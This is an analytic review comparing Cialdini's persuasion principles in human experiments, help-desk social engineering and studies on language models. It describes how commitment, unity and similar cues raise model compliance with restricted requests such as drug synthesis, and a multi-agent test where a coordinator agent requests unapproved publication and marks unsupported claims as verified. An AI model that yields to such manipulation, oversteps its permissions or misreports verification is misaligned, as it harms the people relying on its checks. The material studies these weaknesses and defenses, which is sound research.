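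Other evidence fits the theory less well. Gorassini and Olson measured how people saw themselves after the small request and before the large one. Those who had done the small favor rated themselves as more helpful on average and were more likely to grant the large request. But the participants who had come to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely to agree than the control group.

Events between the two requests also pose a problem. Dolinski, a Polish psychologist, found that people normally get several requests a day and refuse some of them. If one favor could change how a homeowner saw himself, refusing another request the next morning should change it back, and the effect should be gone long before the second request two weeks later.

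Cialdini attributes the technique's effect to people's wish to be consistent. He and two colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much people valued consistency, then asked them to complete a 50-item survey. Among those who valued it highly, 66 percent agreed if they had first answered three short questions, compared with 50 percent if they hadn't. Among the others, 68 percent agreed after the short questions and 71 percent without them. Cialdini's explanation predicts this pattern, but the two high-scoring groups had only about 50 people each, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

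Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes work at once, including self-perception, consistency, conformity and reactance (the urge to resist pressure). This would help explain the uneven results, since some of these processes increase compliance and others reduce it. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any result will fit some mixture of them.

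### Each step of a service call

A help-desk worker opens a ticket in the name the caller gives, finds the account, confirms a detail and asks what has gone wrong. By the time the caller asks for a new password, the worker has treated him as the named employee several times. Refusing now is more awkward than refusing at the start, since it implies that the earlier steps were a mistake.

*Commitment and Consistency*, a social engineering guide for security practitioners, describes how people stand by a commitment by finding more reasons for it, even when it leads to a bad outcome. *Influence Perception of Commitment and Consistency*, an entry in the catalog of attack patterns kept by the American research organization MITRE, describes attackers who get the target to do minor tasks, and adds that people who comply with one request become more likely to agree to others of similar type and effort.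 On a service call, the dangerous request often takes about as much effort as the harmless ones. Resetting a password may need no more clicks than looking up a record, so the worker has no obvious signal that the stakes have risen.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether a small first request makes service staff more likely to grant a larger one. The evidence consists of descriptions of cases, such as the one in Black Hills Information Security's *Social Engineering – Sometimes It's Too Easy*. A security tester, whose job was to get a client's help desk to reset five users' passwords, posed as an employee on maternity leave who couldn't open her email. When the help desk worker asked for an employee number, the tester said it wasn't to hand and asked her to look it up by last name, which she did.

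The look-up was a small favor that may have made the next one easier to get. But it also let the caller past a check, which would have helped even if commitment has no effect on staff. Similarly, attackers who make several calls to collect details before asking for a reset benefit from the details whether or not commitment plays a part. They may reach a different worker each time, one who hasn't agreed to any earlier request.

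The laboratory results give some reason to expect a weak effect on staff. A password reset isn't a charitable cause, and the worker is paid to help, so she has an outside explanation for her favors. The same caller also makes all the requests in one call, and the technique backfired for Chartrand and colleagues under those conditions. On the other hand, a worker who has looked up an account may see the reset as part of the same job, whereas a passer-by would see a second favor for a pushy stranger. She could also keep helping because it feels awkward to stop, even if her view of herself hasn't changed.

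A phone experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Callers would ask for the same reset in every call, but in half of the calls they would first ask for something harmless. That first request would have to give them nothing that helped them pass the identity check.

### A model that has already answered

In the 2026 Wharton study, the three models answered the drug question on its own in 47 percent of 9,000 conversations. When they had first answered an easier question of the same kind, the rate was 83 percent. This 36-point increase was the largest for any principle, followed by 22 points for unity. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, more than twice what the 1984 meta-analysis found for people.

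The effects were larger in the 2025 study. After giving a milder insult, GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk in all 1,000 conversations, compared with 18.8 percent when asked directly. After explaining how to make a harmless substance, it answered the drug question in all 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.7 percent when asked directly.

The control in both studies was the target question alone. The test version added an earlier question on the same subject, a detailed answer to it, and the model's own authorship of that answer. Any of these could have caused the lift.

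Answering one question doesn't always make a model more likely to comply with the next request. Compliance rose when Meincke and colleagues used two questions of the same form. In Jordan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped complying with requests for a hostile opinion after it had answered a neutral factual question.

The way models produce text may explain why form matters. A model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the conversation already contains a question about how to make something and a full answer, and the user then asks another question of the same form, another full answer is likely. If the earlier answer was careful and neutral, the next one is likely to be too. This explanation doesn't require the model to see itself as helpful or to feel discomfort at being inconsistent.

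In 2025, Meincke and colleagues noted that written dialogue often contains a statement followed by a request that fits it, and they expected a model to have learned this pattern. This explanation is related to the one above but concerns the model's training rather than its current input, and both could be true.

Some differences between models and people can be tested. A small request still affected Freedman and Fraser's homeowners two weeks later, but a model with no stored memory of earlier chats should lose the effect when the user opens a new conversation. Researchers could also write the first answer themselves and insert it as if the model had produced it. If compliance rose by the same amount, the effect would not depend on the model having decided anything. They could then attribute the same answer to someone else. If that made no difference either, "consistency" would be the wrong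 word, because the model would just be following an example. Neither Wharton study reports such a comparison.

Lehr and colleagues' work on GPT-4o is some evidence for a more humanlike process. They found that the model's imitation of cognitive dissonance depended on whether it had a free choice, as dissonance does in people. But a prompt that offers a choice also differs in wording from one that doesn't, so the wording alone could still explain the result.

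### An agreement to write a draft

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested commitment with a stricter control and a task closer to service work. The targets were AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by requesting actions from software or other agents. The dangerous action was publishing a document, which, like resetting a password, is acceptable only with approval.

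In each run, a coordinator agent prepares a short briefing about a fictional event or resource, with other agents available to research, verify and publish it. The coordinator can see a record of what its user has permitted. In the commitment test, that record shows no approval to release the briefing outside the organization. Another agent, assigned to mislead, claims the release is approved and asks for it. Boots counted an unauthorized request whenever the coordinator asked for the release anyway.

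All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning step switched off. Of the 1,260 runs, 480 tested authority, 240 tested commitment, 480 tested defenses, and 60 tested whether an attacker does better when it adapts to the coordinator's replies.

In the main commitment comparison, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a sourced briefing and have the evidence reviewed separately. Both versions contained this agreement and the same false claim of approval, requested release and permission record. In the control, the misleading agent's message ended by asking the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits. In the test version, it ended by citing the earlier agreement in support of the release.

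The coordinator made unauthorized requests in 26 of 60 runs (43.3 percent) when the message did not cite the agreement and in 58 of 60 (96.7 percent) when it did. In 32 of the 60 matched pairs, it made the request only when the message cited the agreement, and no pair showed the reverse. The briefings were correct and properly supported in both versions.

This control removes the main weakness of the Wharton comparison. The Wharton control conversations had no first exchange, so the lift includes everything that a first exchange adds. In Boots' experiment both coordinators had agreed to the same thing, so the lift measures only the effect of reminding one of them. The experiment doesn't show what the agreement does when nobody mentions it.

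Boots also ran two secondary conditions, and they complicate the result:

| What came before the request to release | Runs with an unauthorized request |
|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 60 of 60 |
| The coordinator only acknowledged a message | 4 of 60 |
| An agreement, which the request did not cite | 26 of 60 |
| An agreement, which the request cited | 58 of 60 |

With no earlier exchange, the coordinator asked for the unauthorized release every time. Violations were less frequent when there was an earlier agreement that nobody cited, and citing it brought the rate back almost to where it had been. One possible reason for the drop is that the agreement included a promise to mark claims as verified only with supporting evidence. A model that continues in the manner of its own earlier text might become more careful after such a promise. The control's invitation to judge the proposal on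 its merits could also have encouraged caution. In either case, the appeal to the agreement may have worked mainly by canceling that caution. This is only a guess, because Boots warns that the no-history condition changes too much to isolate the effect of the appeal.

The coordinators in the acknowledgment condition avoided the unauthorized request, which makes the condition look the safest, but they did so by never requesting the research and checking that the task required. In 38 of the 60 runs, they labeled unsupported claims as verified.

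The two main versions also differ in more than the appeal. In the pair that Boots prints, the test message mentions the external release in its text. The control message mentions it only in a separate data field, and its text asks the coordinator to check some details. The reminder may therefore have made the request clearer as well as invoking the agreement. Boots acknowledges that the appeal could have changed the request's "instructional force" and suggests testing several paraphrases.

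### Authority and defenses in the same experiment

The authority test found no effect, but it could hardly have found one. When the misleading agent asked the coordinator to mark a claim as verified without evidence, the coordinator never did, whether or not the agent claimed to be in charge of verification. When the agent asked for an unapproved release, the coordinator requested it in all 60 runs with the claim of authority and all 60 without it. The rate was already at its limit, as it was with the three large phone carriers. The result doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B resists authority, but it does show that the model was very bad at respecting permissions.

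The coordinator broke a rule in all 30 runs with a fixed attacker and in all 30 with an adaptive one, so here too the adaptive attacker could not raise the rate.

For the defense test, Boots gave the coordinator different kinds of help. With no extra help, it made unauthorized requests in 47.5 percent of 80 attacks. Showing it where each claim had come from raised the rate to 76.25 percent. It isn't clear why, though knowing the source of a report doesn't tell an agent what it is allowed to do with the information. In a third version, the coordinator got the results of trusted checks on the evidence and instructions to check the evidence and the scope of its permission, and the rate fell to 15 percent.

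In the conclusion, Boots reports a drop of 61 points, from 76.25 to 15 percent. Compared with no extra help, the drop is 32.5 points, which better measures what the defense would add for someone who had not already made things worse. With the defense, the coordinator still completed all 80 tasks that involved no attack, including 40 in which the user had approved a release. Boots can't say how much of the benefit came from the check results and how much from the instructions. The remaining unauthorized requests did no damage, because a separate program compared every request with the permission record and blocked any that the record didn't cover.

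These results come from one small model, two invented tasks and simulated releases. The attacker was a copy of the target and was restricted in what it could write, so a more capable attacker might do better. A larger model with reasoning switched on might notice that the permission record shows a refusal, and reminding it of an old agreement could then have little effect. The models in the 2026 Wharton study did reason, and commitment still influenced them more than any other principle, but their conversations contained no permission record to check.

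## Reciprocity, liking and shared identity

Reciprocity, liking and unity all depend on a relationship between the person asking and the person asked. The asker has done the other person a favor, is pleasant company, or belongs to the same group. A caller can seem pleasant or claim to be a colleague within the first minute. Doing a service worker a favor is harder, because the caller has almost nothing to give.

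### A drink and some raffle tickets

Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment on reciprocity in 1971. His participants, 81 men at Stanford University, thought they had come to judge art alongside another volunteer, who was actually Regan's assistant. During a break, the assistant left the room and came back either empty-handed or with two cans of soda, one for the participant. Later he asked the participant to buy some raffle tickets, and the men who had received a soda bought more.

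A free soda might simply put people in a good mood, so Regan included a condition in which the experimenter gave them the drink. The blog post *Behaviour Change* (2015) concludes that the favor worked because the men felt obliged to return it.

Regan also had the assistant act pleasantly in some sessions and unpleasantly in others. The assistant sold more tickets when acting pleasantly, whether or not there was a drink, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, whereas the favor had a clear effect. With 81 men spread over six combinations, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of liking.

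Few callers can do the worker a favor comparable to buying a soda. Jones and colleagues counted commitment and reciprocity together, and found one or the other in only about a quarter of their recorded calls.

### Asking for too much first

A caller can make a concession without giving anything up. In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. If people see the smaller request as a concession, they may feel they should concede something in return.

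In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people respond to a concession by making one themselves. They asked some of 72 students at Arizona State University to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours instead, and 50 percent agreed. Of the students who heard only the zoo request, 16.7 percent agreed.

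A third group heard about both tasks and could choose either. If the zoo trip merely looked easy beside two years of counseling, this group should have agreed to it about as often as the first. Only 25.0 percent agreed, so the contrast explains at most a small part of the gain. Unlike the first group, the third had not refused someone who then backed down.

These percentages represent 12, 4 and 6 students out of 24. With groups that small, the true gain over asking directly could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 points.

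Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and got compliance rates similar to the original ones, as reported in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* Their assistants asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions, according to Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

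The average effect of the door-in-the-face technique across all experiments is much smaller than the effect in Cialdini's 1975 study. Jordan cites a meta-analysis with an odds ratio of 1.46, compared with 5 in the 1975 study. Starting from the same 16.7 percent compliance, an odds ratio of 1.46 would raise compliance to about 23 percent, a gain of 6 points compared with Cialdini's 33. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports that the technique has a correlation of 0.14 with saying yes and 0.08 with actually doing what was asked. If half of all participants comply, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54 percent comply with the technique and 46 percent without it.

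The successful replication doesn't conflict with these averages. The review found that the technique worked better on students and when few people agreed to the plain request, and earlier reviews found that it needs a good cause. The zoo trip studies in Arizona and Cologne both met all of these conditions. The replication shows that the original result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show that the size of the effect is typical.

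Psychologists still disagree about why the door-in-the-face technique works. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrated the problem with a *Blondie* comic strip. Blondie comes home with a new hat, dress and shoes, her husband objects, and she gets to keep the hat. Her smaller request was both a concession and cheaper to grant, so either could have persuaded him.

Reciprocity doesn't easily explain why people who refuse a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one, because the effect fades sooner than people usually forget a favor. In 1975, Arnie Cann and colleagues phoned people on behalf of a road safety organization. When asked only to hand out some brochures, 62 percent agreed. Nearly 90 percent agreed right after refusing a bigger task, but only half did when the second request came a week or more later. The size of the concession doesn't seem to matter either, though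 reciprocity implies that a bigger concession should create a stronger sense of obligation.

Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge attributed the door-in-the-face technique to guilt rather than reciprocity. People feel guilty about refusing a good cause, and agreeing to a smaller request relieves the guilt, which fades within days. This explains why the technique works less well for salespeople, since hardly anyone feels guilty about not buying something. But guilt doesn't easily explain why the technique generally fails when a different person makes the second request, since helping anyone could relieve the guilt.

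*To comply or not comply* reported a similar result in 1975. People first refused to answer 50 questions, and then a different organization asked them to answer 30. Of these people, 21.9 percent agreed, compared with 33.3 percent of people who received only the second request. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but a refusal with no concession after it did not increase agreement.

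A help-desk call meets some of the conditions for door-in-the-face, because the same caller makes both requests within a few minutes. But the requests aren't for a charitable cause, and an extreme or improper opening request can make people less likely to comply than if they were asked directly. A caller who starts with something outrageous may make the worker suspicious.

### A runner in the wrong shirt

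Liking someone doesn't always change how people treat them. *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction*, a paper from the same year as Regan's, mentions an experiment in which participants who strongly liked a potential victim were no less violent toward him.

Mark Levine and colleagues tested shared identity in 2005 on supporters of the football club Manchester United. Each supporter, walking alone between two university buildings, saw a runner fall and clutch his ankle. When the runner wore a Manchester United shirt, 12 of 13 supporters stopped to help. When he wore a shirt from the rival club Liverpool, 3 of 10 stopped, and when he wore a plain shirt, 4 of 12 did.

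In a second experiment, the researchers told United supporters that the study was about football fans in general. Most of them helped the runner in the Liverpool shirt as well, but few helped the one in the plain shirt. The runner in the Liverpool shirt was still a rival, but the supporters were now thinking of themselves as football fans.

The experiments tested whether supporters would help a runner who asked for nothing, and helping broke no rule. A worker who resets a password for a supposed colleague has to agree to a request and break a rule.

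### Friendly callers and supposed colleagues

Liking appeared in about three-quarters of the calls that Jones and colleagues coded. Much of a friendly caller's behavior is good manners, so it is useless as a warning sign. An employee who really is locked out will also be polite and thank the worker for looking up the account.

William Crano and John Sivacek suggested in 1982 that gratitude and a smile reward people for helping and make them more likely to help again. A caller can thank a service worker after each small step of a call. A worker who has enjoyed the conversation may also find it awkward to ask for proof of identity at the end.

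Claiming to be a colleague adds little to a pretext at an internal help desk, which expects all its callers to be colleagues. The claim is much stronger at a call center that serves customers, because the worker may think the checks on customers don't apply to a caller from another department. That caller is also claiming to have permission, so his success wouldn't show whether shared identity or authority had persuaded the worker.

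The staff of an outside contractor, such as Cognizant's agents at the Clorox help desk, have a different employer from the caller. But they may think of themselves as part of the caller's company, much as Levine's supporters could think of themselves as football fans.

Service workers bend rules for people they feel close to. Marketing researchers call it "sweethearting" when frontline staff give friends free or discounted goods without permission. In a 2006 study of "prosocial rule breaking", Elizabeth Morrison found that employees sometimes break rules on purpose to help a coworker or serve a customer better. Her term fits the carrier staff who gave callers hints about the security questions.

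A real friend at the till may have a different effect from a stranger who has been charming for ten minutes. The test calls to phone carriers and domain companies don't show whether the effects differ, because the callers didn't set out to vary their manner. In the emails that Tóth and colleagues sent, appeals to helpfulness and an apparent origin inside the company were more closely associated with unsafe actions than urgency was, but only weakly. People can also ignore an email without being rude, which is harder to do with someone they are talking to.

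### Notes, praise and a sister

Meincke and colleagues tested all three principles on models. The table gives compliance in the control and then with the cue:

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Drug request, 2025 | Drug requests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

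In 2026, liking and reciprocity had the smallest lifts of the seven principles, 7 points each, and unity had the second largest at 22.

The reciprocity experiments on models compared a large favor with a small one, whereas Regan compared a favor with no favor. In the 2026 example, the user supplies notes on a related, easier question, copied out by hand in the test version and only photographed in the control. The 7-point increase therefore measures how much more the models complied when the favor had taken more work.

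The effect of the gift itself is less clear. The three models answered the bare question 47 percent of the time, more often than with either kind of notes. If that is a fair comparison, the gift made the models less likely to comply, and a gift that took more effort made up only part of the drop. A model also has no use for the notes. Their main effect may be to fill the conversation with material on a sensitive subject, which could prompt a refusal or set an example to follow. Testing a gift on an unrelated topic would separate the effect of the favor from the effect of its content.

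For liking, the 2026 test version praised the model's explanations of the subject, while the control mentioned only that the model had discussed the subject before. In their reasoning, newer models sometimes identified the flattery, which may be why the lift was small. In 2025, flattery could barely increase compliance with the drug request because the control rate was already 99.9 percent. The control rate for the insult request was much lower, and praise raised it by 21 points. The average lift of about 10.5 points describes neither request.

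The unity and authority prompts, unlike those for most pairs of principles, are similar enough to compare. In both, the model plays a student whom someone approaches with the question. In the unity prompts, the models complied 23 percent of the time when a stranger asked and 45 percent when the student's sister did. The increase was smaller in the authority prompts, from 25 percent for a stranger to 35 percent for a famous scientist.

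However, the sister in the prompt is the student's, not the model's. The model writes what a person in that scene might do. The student also knows the sister, probably likes her and has little reason to suspect her, so the 22 points could come from trust or liking as much as from shared identity. A fellow student would have been a closer match for the caller who poses as a colleague.

Meincke and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model would learn these patterns from text in which gifts and praise come before agreement. For unity, they noted only that phrases such as "fellow Americans" often come before requests, not how people respond to those requests. Yet unity had a much larger effect than reciprocity or liking in both drug comparisons.

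### Sixty hostile questions

The main evidence about door-in-the-face on models is Jordan's September 2026 study of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its 60 questions asked for negative opinions, such as which company in an industry is the least honest. The larger version of each question asked for a full ranking presented as objectively correct.

Jordan compared four conditions:

- the question on its own
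- the question after a harmless factual one on the same topic, which the model answered
- the question after a large request on a different topic, which the model usually refused
- the question after the large version of the same request, which is door-in-the-face

The table shows how often each model gave its opinion. The figures for the unrelated refusal come from a separate run. In that run, the rates for the direct request and for door-in-the-face were within about two points of those shown here.

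| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
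| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

Door-in-the-face raised compliance by 13.7 to 36.5 points over a direct request on the four larger Anthropic models and lowered it by 15.5 to 23.0 points on GPT-5.6 Sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compliance barely changed on the other two models.

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the plain question at similar rates, but on 29 of the 60 questions the technique moved Opus 5 up and Gemini 3.1 Pro down, so willingness to answer the plain question doesn't explain the split. Newer models weren't consistently more resistant either. Of the three Opus models, the effect was largest on Opus 5, the newest, and smallest on Opus 4.8, which came out between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

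The largest gain may not come entirely from door-in-the-face, which requires a refusal. Both judge models counted Opus 5's reply to the large request as a clear refusal only 57.5 percent of the time. In many of the other conversations, it had already given part of the ranking. Opus 5 answered the smaller question 42.3 percent of the time after a clear refusal, and about 97 percent of the time or more otherwise. Of the roughly 395 conversations in which it gave its opinion, about 250 had no clear refusal beforehand. Those look more like foot-in-the-door, since the model had already granted some of what the user wanted.

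Jordan repeated the analysis using only clear refusals and still found a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how he weighted the questions. That is larger than the raw figure of 42.3 percent would suggest, because the questions that led to clear refusals were also ones Opus 5 seldom answered when asked directly. The gain is real but probably a little smaller than the headline figure.

### Why the direct request is the right comparison

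Door-in-the-face would have appeared to work on all nine models, including those where it backfired, if it had been compared with either the harmless question or the unrelated refusal. Against the harmless question, the gains would have ranged from 1 point on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 on Opus 5.

The harmless question is a misleading control because answering one lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. Any technique that lowered compliance less would look like a success in comparison. The extra turn had an effect of its own here, although matching the two versions on length and number of turns seems reasonable.

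Someone trying to influence a model can either use a technique or ask directly, so only the direct-request control shows whether the technique helps them. Cialdini's 16.7 percent was also the rate for a direct request. The other controls help explain how the technique works. For example, the unrelated-refusal control shows how much the concession adds once a model has already refused something, which was between 0.7 and 22.8 points depending on the model.

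Refusing an unrelated request made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer the next question, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. It made Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both OpenAI models less willing, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. The door-in-the-face effect is the sum of the effects of the refusal and the concession. On Haiku 4.5, the concession raised willingness by about 12 points, but the refusal before it had lowered it by about 30.

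### Does the technique carry over?

Meincke and colleagues describe the models' susceptibility to persuasion as "a general property of how today's LLMs behave". Door-in-the-face doesn't fit that description, because it has a small and fairly reliable effect on people but large effects in both directions on models. A prediction based only on research on people would have been wrong for five of the nine models, counting the two whose behavior barely changed.

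Part of the technique carries over to language models. A concession on the same topic worked better than an unrelated refusal on every model, just as people respond to the requester who backed down and not to somebody else. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. The cues help on every model compared with a closely matched control, but often don't help compared with just asking.

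Even the part of reciprocity that carries over to language models may have nothing to do with returning a favor. Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. Most of Opus 5's refusals of the plain questions amounted to "I would only be guessing," which rules out an objective ranking but not an opinion. If a model refuses because the content is harmful, the same reason applies to a smaller amount of that content.

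His second experiment fits this account. He used requests from public refusal tests that six of the models sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or a message to send. Door-in-the-face produced no significant gain on any model. When he rewrote 265 of the requests to ask for an explanation of the topic instead, the models consistently answered 263 of them. This is fairly reassuring for a security team, because the technique worked on requests for only an opinion but not on requests for something a person could use.

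The backfiring doesn't seem to come from models recognizing the tactic. None of the 5,400 replies after the larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, though a reply may not show all of a model's reasoning.

Jordan's main results come from one type of question, and he kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. GPT-5.6 Sol always answered 26 of the 60 when asked directly, so the technique could not raise its answer rate on those, although its rate also fell by 13.5 points on the other 34. A different set of questions might well change which models gain. That would make it hard to rank models, and even harder to predict from experiments on people what a technique will do to a particular model.

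The reversal is a practical problem for researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants. A team that tested a fundraising letter on Opus 5 might conclude that asking for too much first doubles the response, while a team that used Gemini 3.1 Pro would conclude that it ruins the appeal. The people who received the letter would probably react much less strongly to the large first request than either model.

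## Whether the same cues work for the same reasons

People and models don't always respond alike. Door-in-the-face, for example, has a small effect on people, but it raises compliance in some models and lowers it in others. Most of Cialdini's cues raise compliance in both, and there are three main explanations of why they work on models. Models may have learned from human text that such cues tend to come before agreement. A cue may also carry information about the request or the person making it, so that the model judges the request differently without yielding to pressure. Or added text may shift a model's answer whatever its content. More than one of these could be true, and the mix probably varies from cue to cue.

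### Patterns learned from people

Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that models learn these responses from their training text, in which people defer to experts, return favors and go easier on members of their own group. Training on human ratings would strengthen the responses, because raters like polite, cooperative answers. The team says it doesn't know exactly why persuasion works on models, and neither of its studies tested this explanation.

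The idea that models learned these responses from people is hard to test, because human text contains almost every response. Some people like flattery and others resent it. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that people also rebel when they detect a tactic, as the newer models did. If both giving in and rebelling count as learned from people, few results could count against the account. The door-in-the-face reversal is one that could, because people don't show that split.

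The part about human ratings is easier to test, by comparing a model before and after it is trained on them. The evidence so far points both ways and is thin, since each result below comes from one pair of models. *MTI* (2026), which profiles models by their behavior, scored the trained version of Llama 3.1 at 0.50 for compliance and the untrained version at 0. *Resisting Correction* (2026) gave a trained and an untrained model hints about how confident to be in an answer. Both followed hints phrased as commands. In natural conversation the untrained model still followed the hints, but the trained one reported 65 percent confidence when the hints averaged 25 percent.

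Models can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better fitted a given literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 percent of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5 percent when they were swapped. The models' rate rose from 29.8 to 64.1 percent, a shift two and a half times as large.

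Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias during training, partly from human ratings. That's a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why the models' bias is larger than people's, since a model that only copied people should show a bias of about the same size. It also doesn't explain the outsized 2025 Wharton effects.

### What a cue tells the model

The cues in the Wharton prompts often change the facts of the situation. Knowledge at Wharton reports that for one substance, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6 percent of the time when a stranger asked and 66 percent when the student's sister did. It is much odder for a stranger to ask how to make a restricted drug than for a sister to ask a chemistry student about chemistry. A model that estimated how likely the question was to be innocent would answer the sister more often, even if it had nothing like family feeling.

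The sizes of the 2026 increases partly fit this. Authority, social proof and unity change who is asking or how ordinary the question seems, and they raised compliance by 10, 19 and 22 points respectively. Praise, handwritten notes and a sign that time is short have little bearing on whether the question is innocent, and they raised it by 7 to 9 points. Commitment fits neither group because it adds an earlier question and answer. The comparison is rough because the control rates differed so much.

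In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after his assistants had all given the same wrong answer, and people often went along. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence, where they go along to be accepted.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's experiment to six frontier models. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times, in separate chats, to see which words it preferred. Then they had it choose between its favorite word and another, first with no other answers shown and then after a list of invented participants who had all picked the other word. With ten participants, the models chose the crowd's word 49 percentage points more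 often if they had sometimes written it themselves. For words they had never written, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to their favorite and zero if it was far off.

This looks like informational influence, since other people's answers ought to count most when someone is undecided. It may also bear on the 2026 Wharton results, because the team chose borderline requests. A cue that worked this way would change the responses to those requests but not to ones the model firmly refuses, which fits the GPT-4o pilot, where compliance with many requests stayed at zero. But choosing a word is very different from breaking a rule, and commitment took GPT-4o mini from almost never answering the drug question to always answering it.

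Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, measured how much weight nine models gave to advice. Each model had one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how often clues and advisers were right. A weight of 1 means the model used an opinion as much as its accuracy justified. The weight was about 0.71 in an investment task, where advisers were right 70 percent of the time, and about 1.55 in a legal task, where they were right only 55 percent of the time.

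The second figure reflects only a small error. An adviser who is right 55 percent of the time should move the odds from 1 to 1.22. With a weight of 1.55, the odds move to about 1.37, as if the adviser were right 58 percent of the time. The models treated the 70 percent adviser as if she were right about 65 percent of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mostly treat advice as information and rely too heavily on the crowd when they are very uncertain. That may be right, but each level of uncertainty was tested on a different subject, so something else about the legal task could explain the difference.

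One result fits the information account badly. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that labeling other respondents as authorities moved models toward those respondents' answer about as much when it was wrong (28 points) as when it was right. The labels could change a model's answer without making it more certain. If the labels worked as evidence, they should have raised the model's certainty.

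### The same answer from nobody

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), two of those researchers, Hu and Qu, later tested whether a model needs a speaker to conform to. They asked six small open models questions from seven public test sets, inserted some text after each answer, and asked again. In the main versions, the text was six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and only the supposed source changed. The table covers the questions that a model first answered correctly.

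| Text before the second attempt | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer with no source | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from named peers | 66.8% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The expert panel raised the rate 69.1 points above the plain request to double-check. Without a named source, the text still raised it 56.2 points, about four-fifths as much. Attributing the answer to numbered people made it less persuasive than attributing it to nobody. A researcher who had tested only the expert panel would have credited authority with nearly all of the increase, when authority accounted for about 13 points.

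Hu and Qu interpret the effect as a response to evidence more than to social pressure. An inserted "retrieved reference" persuaded the models about as well as the expert panel did. In a smaller test, two of the models abandoned 85 to 99 percent of their answers when the lines were introduced as coming from a person, a database, an expert or a reference, and 52 percent when they were introduced as an unrelated random string.

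That last figure fits poorly with their interpretation. A random string provides no evidence, yet the models still changed half of their correct answers. This suggests that repeating an answer in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce it, whatever credibility the model assigns to the source.

The study is a limited guide to persuasion because its largest model had nine billion parameters, most questions were multiple-choice, and none involved a refusal. The models could also have treated a bare assertion in a prompt as the user's own opinion, in which case the prompt still had a speaker. To check this, Hu and Qu put the wrong answer inside a corrupted log file, and the models still abandoned 67.7 percent of their correct answers.

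### Cues that point both ways

If answers shifted merely because text was added, a cue favoring one option should have the same effect as a cue favoring the other. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, using forced choices such as which of two groups to save from death. They wrote two versions of each cue, one favoring each option, and compared both with a prompt that had no cue.

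The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 points on average, while running the same prompt again shifted them by 1 to 2.5. In the most extreme case, a sentence about which group a thoughtful assistant would favor moved a DeepSeek model's choices from 47 percent to either 2 or 95 percent, depending on the group it named. The effects also persisted when compared with those of irrelevant sentences with similar grammar, so the content of the cue matters, at least in forced choices. On one set of questions, though, 17.7 percent of the significant effects went in the opposite direction from the cue.

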